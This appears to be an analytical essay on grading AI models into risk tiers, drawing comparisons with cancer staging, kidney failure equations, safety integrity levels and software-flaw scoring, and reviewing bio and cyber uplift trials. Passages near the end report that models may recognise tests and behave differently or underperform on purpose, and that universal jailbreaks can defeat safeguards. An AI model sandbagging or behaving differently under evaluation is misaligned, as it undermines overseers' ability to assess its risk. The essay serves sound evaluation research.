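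A different scheme ranked first on each of the four criteria, so the best choice depends partly on what the stages are for. Consistency would matter most to someone comparing two treatments, who needs groups of similar patients. Balance would matter more for a registry that needs enough patients in every group.

When models in the same tier differ in risk, the tier fails on hazard consistency, which requires members of a group to have similar risk. Judged by scores on Irregular's network challenges, OpenAI's cyber tiers would also do badly on discrimination, which requires risk to differ between groups, because 82% of the variance in scores lay within tiers. However, those scores measure ability rather than harm. AI developers wrote their thresholds from threat models and expert judgement, much as cancer committees wrote the official stages for mouth cancer. Groome and colleagues' results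 are a reason to test such groupings, though a single study of one type of cancer can't show that expert-designed stages usually perform badly.

Balance also limits how finely a committee can divide its stages. In the colorectal table, stage IIC has only 167 patients, and its 95% confidence interval (24.6% to 41.8%) overlaps with that of IIB (34.5% to 49.7%). Chu and colleagues found no significant difference in survival between IIB and IIC, even in their much larger sample. Without enough cases, a committee can't tell whether a new stage separates patients by risk, and an AI developer dividing a tier of seven models has far less evidence.

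### Biological markers in breast cancer

Some cancers differ in ways that their size and spread don't reveal. In breast cancer, hormone receptors and a protein called HER2 help predict survival and which drugs will work. The eighth edition of the AJCC's staging manual therefore introduced a "prognostic stage", which combines size and spread with these markers and the tumour's grade (how abnormal its cells look).

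According to *Validation of the AJCC prognostic stage for HER2-positive breast cancer*, researchers developed the new stage from a national patient database and validated it in separate groups of patients in Texas and California. The validation showed that some patients had no stage under the rules, so the AJCC revised the rules.

*Discriminatory Ability and Clinical Utility of the AJCC7 and AJCC8 Staging Systems* applied the new system to 4,151 patients and found that 36.0% moved to a lower stage and 7.0% to a higher one. Another 4.6% could not be staged because their records lacked a marker result or the tumour's grade. The extra precision depends on tests that not every hospital carries out. An AI framework that placed models using evidence about attackers or propensity would have the same difficulty if a developer had not collected that evidence.

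The new stages separated younger patients by survival better than the anatomical ones did, according to *Validation of the 8th edition of the American Joint Committee on Cancer*. *AJCC 8th edition prognostic staging provides no better discriminatory ability* covered 31,941 patients in a US registry with triple-negative breast cancer, which has neither hormone receptors nor excess HER2. The new system moved 62.4% of them to a higher stage but predicted their survival no better than the old one.

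This is probably because these patients all have the same results on the receptor and HER2 tests, so those tests can't separate them. An added measurement reduces variation within a stage only if its results differ among the cases in that stage. For example, a test of whether a model can solve short hacking problems would no longer help divide a tier in which every model solves nearly all of them.

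Adding markers also multiplies the number of combinations. Compton (2023) counts 768 of them for breast cancer in the eighth edition:

4 (T) × 4 (N) × 2 (M) × 3 (grade) × 2 (HER2) × 2 (oestrogen receptor) × 2 (progesterone receptor) = 768

Each further yes-or-no marker would double the total, and ten more would take it past 780,000. Compton concludes that at that point doctors need a calculator that estimates an individual probability from a patient's results. The AJCC had already begun to prepare for this. Kattan, Hess and colleagues (2016) report in *American Joint Committee on Cancer acceptance criteria for inclusion of risk models* that the committee increasingly saw a need for more personal predictions than stages provide. Because judging a risk model is complicated, it held a two-day meeting to decide which models to accept.

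### The Will Rogers phenomenon

Better diagnosis can raise average survival in every stage without helping any patient. This is called the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke attributed to the comedian that people who moved from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states.

Suppose six patients have cancer. Doctors think four of them have early disease, but one of the four has a small metastasis that their equipment can't detect. A better scanner then reveals it, and the doctors move that patient, who will live for six years, to the late stage.

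| | Early stage, years of survival | Average | Late stage, years of survival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new scanner | 12, 10, 8, 6 | 9 | 4, 2 | 3 |
| After the new scanner | 12, 10, 8 | 10 | 6, 4, 2 | 4 |

Moving one patient from the early stage to the late stage raises average survival by a year in both, but every patient lives as long as before, and the average for all six stays at seven years. The averages rise because that patient had the shortest survival in the early stage and has the longest in the late one.

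Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985), in *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*, found that lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 had higher six-month survival than patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964, both overall and in each of the three main stages. The 1977 patients had undergone many new imaging procedures, which revealed metastases that doctors would previously have missed and so moved some patients into later stages. The 1977 patients also benefited from a "zero-time shift", meaning that they had started from a better point when judged on the older diagnostic evidence. This shift can raise the overall average, which reclassification alone cannot do.

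Feinstein and colleagues then grouped the patients by symptoms, which new scanners don't change. The two groups had similar survival.

*What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* applies the same reasoning to a standard for lung cancer surgeons based on how thoroughly they examine lymph nodes. A more thorough examination moves patients with hidden cancer into a higher stage, so survival rises in both the lower and higher stages. The standard can therefore appear to work even if nobody benefits. Measuring survival across all patients avoids this error.

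AI developers could make the same mistake with averages for each tier. In the earlier example of four models, the two in the lower tier had expected harms of 1 and 2 units, and the two in the upper tier had 4 and 40. If better elicitation showed that the model with 2 units belonged in the upper tier, the lower average would fall from 1.5 to 1 and the upper average from 22 to about 15, but total harm would still be 47 units. A precautionary rating has the same effect when it moves the most dangerous model in the lower tier into the upper tier, where it is the least dangerous. A developer that wants to show that risk has fallen should therefore report the total across its models, or classify old and new models using the same tests.

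### Kidney stages and a risk equation

Doctors stage chronic kidney disease mainly by how much blood the kidneys filter each minute, which they estimate from a blood test. Stage 3 used to cover filtration rates from 30 to 59. In 2012, the international guideline group KDIGO split it at 45 into stages 3a and 3b, because patients near the bottom of the range faced considerably higher risks of kidney failure and death than patients near the top.

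KDIGO also added three categories for albuminuria, the leaking of a protein called albumin into the urine. At any given filtration rate, patients who leak more albumin tend to have worse outcomes. The split had made the filtration scale finer, and albuminuria added a second kind of information. The six filtration bands and three albuminuria categories form a grid of 18 cells.

The kidney failure risk equation gives each patient a probability of kidney failure. Its simplest version uses age, sex, filtration rate and albuminuria. *A validation study of the kidney failure risk equation* (Ali, Donne and Kalra, 2021) describes it as predicting the risk of end-stage kidney disease over two and five years for patients in stages 3a to 5. The stage thus determines which patients the equation applies to, and the probability can guide their care. For example, a 2021 guideline from NICE, which advises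 the health service in England on treatment, recommends referring patients to a specialist if their five-year risk is above 5%.

The equation has the form

risk = 1 − *S*^exp(*L*)

Here *S* is the share of patients with reference characteristics who avoid kidney failure over the period, and *L* is a weighted sum of a patient's differences from that reference. A patient with a higher *L* has a higher estimated risk, whatever the value of *S*.

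Researchers judge an equation that predicts kidney failure by its discrimination and its calibration. They usually measure discrimination with the C-statistic, which is roughly the chance that the equation assigns the higher risk to whichever of two patients reaches kidney failure first. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the share of patients whose kidneys fail.

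*The Kidney Failure Risk Equation for prediction of end stage renal disease* tested the equation in British primary care and found a C-statistic of 0.933 over two years and 0.926 over five. The equation was less well calibrated. It sets *S*, a reference patient's probability of avoiding kidney failure for five years, at 0.9365, but the value that fitted the British patients was 0.9570. Using the British value lowers the reference patient's risk from 6.4% to 4.3%, and lowers the risk of a patient with four times the reference hazard (an exp(*L*) of 4) from 23% to 16%.

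This correction doesn't change how patients rank, but it can change whether a doctor refers them. The reference patient would be above NICE's 5% limit for referral under the original equation and below it under the corrected one. Deciding whom to see first requires only good discrimination, but applying a fixed limit also requires good calibration. AI developers likewise need good calibration if they want to compare a model's risk with a limit on acceptable risk.

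The equation's performance also varies between groups of patients.

| Patients | C-statistic, two years | C-statistic, five years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| British primary care | 0.933 | 0.926 | Predicted too much risk before recalibration |
| Australian patients | 0.98 | 0.96 | Predicted too much risk |
| Patients with type 2 diabetes | 0.843 | 0.801 | Separated only the lowest risk group clearly from its neighbours |
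| Patients with advanced kidney disease | 0.77 | 0.76 | Over two years, overestimated the higher risks from age 80 |

The Australian figures come from *The kidney failure risk equation predicts kidney failure*, the diabetes figures from *Investigation of end-stage kidney disease risk prediction in an ethnically diverse cohort*, and the advanced disease figures from *The Effect of Age on Performance of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation*.

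The last row matters most for variation within a tier. The equation ranks patients very well when some are mildly ill and others are close to kidney failure, because those two groups are easy to tell apart. It was much worse at ranking patients who all had advanced disease. Similarly, a test that easily separates an early chatbot from Astra may be much worse at ranking the models within OpenAI's High tier, and a developer needs that ranking when choosing safeguards for those models.

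The equation can also underestimate risk. *The kidney failure risk equation in people with CKD and multimorbidity* assessed its calibration without allowing for the chance that patients would die of something else first. In most of these analyses, there were 1.01 to 2.18 times as many kidney failures as predicted. A widely used estimate can therefore be wrong by a factor of two, even with a clear outcome and large groups of patients.

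### Safety integrity levels

Engineers rate safety systems on a scale that was quantitative from the start. In a chemical plant, such a system might consist of a pressure sensor, a controller and a valve that closes when the pressure gets too high. Engineers use the international standard IEC 61508 to assign it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For systems that have to act only occasionally, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails when it is needed. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) lists these ranges.

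| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |

Two systems at the same level can differ in reliability by up to a factor of ten. Engineers therefore know the maximum variation within each level, which nobody knows for OpenAI's High tier or for a top tier with no upper limit, such as Critical. Levels that each span the same ratio also suit quantities that vary by orders of magnitude. If each level covered an equal difference in probability instead, almost all the useful distinctions would fall within a single level.

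A factor of ten still matters when an engineer has to decide whether a plant is safe enough. For a simple system with a single valve, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly

failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

Suppose a valve develops dangerous faults at a rate of 0.008 a year, counting only faults that stay hidden until someone tests the valve. A fault is equally likely to begin at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The plant needs the valve to close once every ten years, and the owner will accept no more than one accident every 2,000 years.

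| Time between tests | Probability of failure on demand | Level | Expected time between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.002 | SIL 2 | 5,000 years |
| 1 year | 0.004 | SIL 2 | 2,500 years |
| 2 years | 0.008 | SIL 2 | 1,250 years |
| 3 years | 0.012 | SIL 1 | 833 years |

The first three rows reach SIL 2, but only the first two meet the owner's limit. Extending the interval from six months to two years quadruples the risk without changing the level, while extending it from two years to three changes the level even though the risk rises by only half. The owner therefore needs the calculated probability to choose a schedule.

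GE Vernova's software for managing these systems lets an engineer who is using an external assessment enter a required probability of failure as well as a level, and it shows an error message if the probability falls outside the range for that level. The engineer and the supplier can then use the level as shorthand and still have a more exact record of the requirement.

A low failure rate alone doesn't qualify a system for a safety integrity level (SIL). ABB's *SIL Methodology Brochure* explains that the system must also meet requirements for its architecture, including how many faults it can tolerate, and for its "systematic capability", which concerns how people designed and implemented it. A system whose failure rate would qualify it for SIL 3 might reach only SIL 2 because a single fault could disable it. These requirements cover weaknesses that a calculation of random faults would miss.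 Critics of purely numerical risk estimates for AI want qualitative evidence for a similar reason.

Unlike AI capability tiers, which grade the source of danger, safety integrity levels (SILs) grade the protection against it. A similar scale for AI safeguards could have one level for measures that let through 1% to 10% of harmful attempts and another for measures that let through 0.1% to 1%. A framework could then require stronger protection for the more capable of two models in the same tier.

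### Severe flaws that nobody exploits

Companies have more software flaws than they can fix at once, so they need to rank them. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a base severity score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7 to 8.9 count as "high", and scores of 9 or more as "critical". *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) explains that the base score rests on expert judgements about the impact of an attack and how easy it would be. For example, a flaw exploitable over the internet scores higher than one that requires access to the device.

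Unlike CVSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw, and it has no named bands. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) introduced it as a formula simple enough for a spreadsheet, which predicted exploitation within 12 months of a flaw's disclosure. EPSS now uses machine learning to predict exploitation over the next 30 days, and its scores change daily. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists inputs including the vendor, the age of the flaw, online discussion and whether anyone has published working attack code.

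*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) defines two measures of how well a rule picks out the flaws that matter: efficiency, the share of prioritised flaws that attackers exploit, and coverage, the share of exploited flaws that the rule prioritises. FIRST, the industry body that maintains both scoring systems, compared two rules using attacks in October 2023. The results below are scaled to 1,000 published flaws, of which attackers exploited about 28 that month.

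| Rule | Flaws to fix | Exploited flaws among them | Exploited flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 574 | 23 | 5 |
| Fix everything with an EPSS probability of 10% or more | 27 | 18 | 10 |

Attackers exploited about 4% of the software flaws that CVSS rated high or critical in severity, compared with 65% of those that EPSS gave more than a 10% chance of being exploited. Fixing only the flaws above that EPSS cut-off took about a twentieth of the work of fixing all those that CVSS rated high or critical, and it covered nearly two-thirds of the exploited flaws. But it missed twice as many exploited flaws as the CVSS rule did. A company that could not tolerate a single successful attack might lower the EPSS cut-off and accept more work.

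EPSS can't replace CVSS, because it does not estimate the damage from an attack or account for a company's own defences. Multiplying the chance of exploitation by the damage gives a better order of priority. A flaw rated critical that has a 0.5% chance of exploitation and would cost $10 million has an expected loss of $50,000, while one rated high that has a 40% chance and would cost $2 million has an expected loss of $800,000. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) reports that defenders often combine CVSS, EPSS and other data to set priorities.

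Some organisations also use a decision tree called SSVC. They answer questions about whether anyone is exploiting a software flaw, how much control an attack would give, how exposed the system is and what harm the organisation would suffer. The answers lead directly to a decision. This is close to judging each case separately, except that everyone answers the same questions.

EPSS has weaknesses that an equivalent for AI would probably share. Its scores can change sharply with new information, and FIRST does not publish the underlying data or the model, so outsiders can't fully check how the scores are calculated. Because the model is trained on past attacks, its scores could also become less well calibrated if AI makes exploits much easier to write. FIRST retrains the model regularly, which should correct such errors once enough new attacks have occurred.

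### A label for communication and a number for decisions

Each of these fields kept its coarse levels when it added a finer figure. A cancer stage lets doctors in different hospitals describe a patient in the same terms, and a SIL lets a buyer tell a supplier what kind of system to build. The finer figure helps with decisions for which the level is too coarse, such as when to refer a patient, how often to test a valve or which flaw to repair first.

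An AI framework could combine tiers with risk estimates in the same way. OpenAI could keep High and Critical as public labels that trigger a minimum set of safeguards, then use a risk estimate to decide how strict a filter should be or how many users should have access. Outsiders could still check whether a developer met the minimum and compare its extra measures with a published estimate.

A risk estimate added to a tier label would have to measure something the label leaves out. Albuminuria improved kidney staging because it adds information to the filtration rate, and EPSS is useful because severe flaws differ so much in how likely attackers are to exploit them. For AI models in the same capability tier, the most useful additions may therefore be evidence about safeguards, access and propensity rather than another capability score.

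These fields also provide some support for adding tiers. KDIGO split stage 3 when it had evidence that patients at the two ends faced different risks. The AJCC's split of stage II into IIB and IIC is less convincing, since survival in the two is so similar. An AI developer could follow KDIGO's example and add a threshold only where it has evidence that the models on either side differ in risk, or where they clearly need different safeguards.

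### Limits of the comparison

All of these estimates depend on data about outcomes. Chu and colleagues could compare the survival of nearly 35,000 people, and FIRST sees new exploits every month, but AI developers have no comparable record of severe harm from their models. Without such a record, a developer could copy the form of the kidney equation but would have to guess the weights, and could not detect a calibration error like the one in British primary care.

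The categories in medicine and engineering are also more stable than AI capability tiers. A T4 colon tumour diagnosed in 2012 is much like one diagnosed in 2003, so doctors can follow patients for years and apply the results to new ones. OpenAI placed at least seven models in its High cyber tier within seven months and strengthened its safeguards with each launch. By the time researchers had measured how much harm the first model caused, most users would have moved to another. Medical categories change too, as breast cancer staging has, but they change over years, and researchers can reclassify old patients from their records. Researchers can retest an old AI model only while its developer keeps it available.

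AI safeguards also differ from the valve because they face intelligent opponents. The valve formula assumes that faults occur independently of when the plant needs the valve. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse and share it, so a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts one day may stop far fewer the next. Software security is the closest match because attackers choose which flaws to exploit, which is partly why its estimates need daily updates.

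A scan may miss a tumour, but being scanned does not change how the tumour behaves. An AI model might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and Anthropic concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A doctor who doubts a blood test can repeat it or use a different laboratory, and the errors will tend to average out. But if a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will repeat the error.

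## Whether capability tests can rank models by risk

Finer tiers, risk estimates and arguments about individual models are all based on test results, so their extra detail adds nothing if the tests don't distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. Because there is no record of severe harm to check the tests against, researchers have tried to measure some of the steps between a test score and harm, mostly through trials in which some people can use AI models and others can't.

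### Ranking models and judging their level of risk

A test can have good discrimination and poor calibration, or the reverse. Suppose three models would cause 10, 20 and 60 units of harm a year, and a regulator allows at most 15.

| Model | Actual harm | Harm implied by test X | Harm implied by test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 6 | 30 |

Test X ranks the models perfectly, but its figures are ten times too low, so a regulator using it would allow all three. Test Y gets the average right but can't rank the models, so a regulator using it would block all three, including the acceptable one.

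A framework with one threshold needs a test that is well calibrated only near that threshold. Each additional threshold adds another point where the test has to be accurate, and a continuous estimate needs good calibration across the whole range.

### From a score to harm

Four links connect a benchmark score to harm, and each has a part that nobody has measured well.

| Link | What researchers can measure | What is still unmeasured |
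|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score to real task | How often a model answers questions or completes simulated tasks | Whether it would do as well in a working laboratory or a well-defended network |
| Real task to uplift | How much better people do with a model than without it | How much skilled, determined people would gain over many months |
| Uplift to attempted harm | Misuse that developers detect on their own services | How many more people would try because a model made it easier |
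| Attempted harm to harm done | Damage from past attacks | How well defences would hold against attackers with stronger models |

Errors accumulate along the chain. If each link is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction and the errors are independent, the final estimate is uncertain by a factor of four in either direction. But, as in the ransomware example, errors that affect both models equally don't change their ranking. Two models released in the same month with similar access would face much the same attackers and defences. The links from score to task and from task to uplift matter most for ranking, and researchers have studied them most.

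### A trial in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology content.

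The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 participants with models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

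For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models than of the other group reached the step. Of the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

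The upper end of that interval makes a very large effect unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models. But the interval spans a factor of 3.5, and it estimates the effect of having several frontier models rather than none. The difference between two models in the same tier is probably smaller, so a trial of this size would be unlikely to detect it. Participants could also switch freely between models, so the trial gives no separate result for any of them.

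The effect in the trial was smaller than benchmarks had suggested. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants, had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One explanation is that novices lacked the manual skill to act on good advice. This is consistent with both groups rating YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

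*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) later analysed the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA assembly task and found that much of the advice was wrong. Sixty people in the group with models had requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones, but many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and later used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%. The original count of 56 had made hands-on skill seem to be the main obstacle.

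If a better model had given all 60 people the right advice and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The real gain would probably be smaller, since people who followed bad advice may also have been less skilled at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. The 2025 trial is therefore weak evidence about the models now in OpenAI's High tier for biology. The trial also suggests that uplift may not rise smoothly with test scores, because a model that stops making one crucial mistake could help many more people finish.

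### Other uplift trials

AI models help novices much more with biology tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems from eight benchmarks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models were from about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, where the multiplier was 1.42. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the gap between the multipliers is only a rough guide to how much less models help in the laboratory.

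Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. A benchmark score can therefore overstate what a beginner gets from a model. Two models with the same score could give beginners different uplift if one is better at detecting their confusion or correcting a badly framed question.

The UK AI Security Institute concluded that models make a non-expert almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The laboratory trial instead measured whether people could carry out the work, which is closer to actual harm than writing a protocol and much harder for a novice.

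Tests of the quality of a model's instructions can also give different results from tests of uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights that asked non-experts to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One group planned without a model and then revised its plans with one, a second had no model, and a third had one from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. On one measure, the model gave expert-level instruction across the domains, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. A threshold based on instruction quality would therefore have placed the model in a higher tier in more domains than one based on uplift.

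Researchers have had similar trouble measuring uplift in cyber attacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the UK institute ran with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. AI access generally had no statistically significant effect on whether participants completed a whole attack. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and a task that everyone fails can't distinguish between models. On the easiest attack, the completion rate rose with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical skills. Which of two models provides more uplift could therefore depend on how skilled the attackers are.

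All of these trials compare people who have access to AI with people who don't. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a rarer design that compared two models directly. To help assess Beam's marginal risk, the trial gave novices five hours to plan how to recreate a dangerous virus, using either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3, which was already available. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was an extreme outlier.

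The Beam team concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. Comparing the two models can't establish this on its own, since two equally helpful models would also show no difference. The conclusion also needs evidence from the experts' judgement of the plans themselves or from a group without AI.

A large enough trial could rank two models in the same tier. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a task with one model and 20% succeed with another. Researchers would need about 200 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the rates were 5% and 10%, they would need more than 400 per model. The laboratory trial had 77 people in its AI group, fewer than either comparison would require.

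### How experts interpret a benchmark

Where trials are missing, researchers can ask experts how much a model with a given score would help an attacker. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, did this for the stage of a cyber attack in which a criminal group develops and deploys malware against a large company. They told cybersecurity experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. They presented five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, in order of difficulty. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest task its AI model could solve.

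The experts worked in two groups. Each person made an estimate, discussed it with the others and then revised it. Seven people answered every question, but Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The table gives the average final estimates of the other five.

| Fastest human team's time on the hardest task the model can solve | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
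|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second range is wide largely because the groups disagreed. Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that could solve hard problems. Group B thought isolated puzzles are a poor guide to real attacks, which involve many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to get the most from a model.

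The groups disagreed much more about the level of risk than about how much it rises with task difficulty. Group A thought a model that could do the hardest task would add 47 percentage points to the criminals' chance of success, while Group B thought it would add 13. These figures are 3.3 times Group A's estimate for the 123-minute task and 2.6 times Group B's. Both groups would therefore rank a model that can do the hardest task above one that can do only the 123-minute task, and by a similar ratio. However, Group A's estimate is 2.8 times Group B's for the weaker model and 3.6 times for the stronger one.

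This agreement comes from only five people, who saw the tasks in order of difficulty. Some said this had inclined them to raise their estimates each time. Even so, Murray and colleagues doubt that more hacking challenges would settle the disagreement, and they call for tests that more closely resemble the real activity. SaferAI's later method, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, still uses experts for this step because no direct formula connects scores to risk. The experts estimate every quantity in a scenario at five levels of benchmark performance.

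Forecasters also disagree most about the level of risk. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes two surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the laboratory trial. Before the results were known, the institute asked 77 people to predict them and to estimate the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

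The institute later asked how the forecasters would react if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median estimate roughly doubled, to 0.7%. Most forecasters seem to agree that more uplift means more risk, but even a fivefold uplift would change the median by far less than their original estimates differed.

### How many tiers the tests can support

Measurement error limits the number of useful capability tiers. For example, METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability. Its confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a range of about 2.7 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, that range covers about eleven months of progress. A developer might release several models in that time that METR could not confidently rank.

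Suppose a framework divided time horizons from 1 to 64 hours, a range of six doublings, into equal tiers. Suppose also that every measurement is as uncertain as the one for Mythos Preview, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The last column of the table shows the chance that a model is placed in the right tier, if that tier has others on both sides and the model could be anywhere within it.

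| Width of each tier | Number of tiers | Progress covered by one tier | Models placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 6 | 4 months | 50% |
| 2 doublings | 3 | 8 months | 73% |
| 3 doublings | 2 | 12 months | 82% |

With six tiers, half of the models would be in the wrong one, though most of those would be off by only one tier. A company could not claim much for a label that is wrong so often. With more tiers, the differences between them would mostly reflect errors in the test.

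Ranking models is also easier than the interval implies, because part of the error comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for every model METR tests. If the tasks are unusually easy, every model will seem more capable than it is, but the order may still be right. A developer can therefore often tell that a new model is stronger than an old one without knowing how far either is from a threshold.

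Some of the responses within tiers need only this kind of comparison. OpenAI's monitoring rule for models of "Sol capability or higher" requires testers to compare a model with Sol, and Anthropic's promise of a sabotage report required a comparison with Opus 4.5. Tests that discriminate well are adequate for these responses even if they are poorly calibrated. But the tested ability must still be the one that makes a model dangerous, which is only partly true of a time horizon.

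### When tests stop separating models

Tests become worse at ranking models as scores approach the maximum. On a test of 100 questions, a model that averages 97 correct answers will match or beat one that averages 99 about a fifth of the time. Yet the weaker model makes three times as many mistakes on average, which could matter a great deal in a long attack.

METR writes that companies could once use benchmarks to help rule out danger, because models did worse than experts, but models now outperform experts on most benchmarks. A high score now is weaker evidence that a model is dangerous than a low score on a good test was that a model was safe. By 2026, this problem was common in biology, and it helped create Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity".

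Weak elicitation can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose one model could score 80 and another 70, but testers bring out only 70% of the first model's ability and 90% of the second's. The first will score 56 and the second 63. This could easily happen when testers have years of practice with one company's models and a few days with a new one. Trials with human participants have the same weakness. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants given models never uploaded an image, although photographs of cells or equipment might have helped the models spot a problem.

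Models that behave differently when they recognise a test could also distort the ranking. More capable models are probably better at recognising tests, so this error could be largest for the most dangerous models and make them seem closer in risk to the rest. Companies now consider this behaviour as a standard part of an assessment. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of weapons risks.

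### "Cannot rule out" decisions

When tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, developers often act as if it has. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Zhang and colleagues note that the decision was partly based on Anthropic's own trial on acquiring biological weapons, in which novices did notably better with the model. Anthropic later had the same difficulty with its threshold for AI research, and OpenAI had it with GPT-5.3-Codex and, at first, with Astra. Google DeepMind included this precaution in the definition of its stealth TCL.

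These decisions are sensible when a missed danger would do much more harm than an unnecessary safeguard. But they mean that a tier can include both models that have demonstrated a capability and models that have not been shown to lack it. OpenAI's High tier for cyber attacks contains Sol, which outside testers have watched take over simulated company networks, and GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI put there because it could not show that the model lacked the ability.

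The Mythos Preview interval suggests how much variation this could add. If a developer acts whenever the upper end of an interval that wide reaches a threshold, the tier will include models whose central estimate is only 40% of the threshold. With estimates doubling every four months, the developer would act about five months earlier than if it used the central estimate. Better tests would narrow the tier by removing some of the weaker models, even if the models and the threshold stayed the same.

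A developer could reduce the confusion by publishing two versions of each label, such as "High, demonstrated" and "High, not ruled out". Both would trigger the same minimum safeguards, so protection would not weaken. Outsiders could see which models need better tests, and they would not take a shared label as evidence of equal ability.

A "cannot rule out" rule also gives developers a reason to test well, because uncertainty is enough to trigger safeguards and bad tests make a higher tier more likely. Under a rule that requires proof of danger, a developer can avoid the higher tier by testing badly. However, almost no test can rule out a capability completely, and the developer still decides how much doubt is enough to trigger safeguards.

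### Thresholds set at a benchmark score

A developer can avoid some of this judgement by setting a threshold at a fixed score. In its risk management framework of August 2025, xAI, the company behind the Grok models, set two such limits for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their beliefs under pressure.

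Such limits are clear enough that two people with the same results should agree on whether a model has met them. They also cover refusals and honesty, which capability tests leave out. But the limit on restricted queries doesn't depend on how helpful the answers are. A weak model and a strong one that each answer 4% of dangerous requests would both pass, even if the strong one's answers were far more useful to an attacker.

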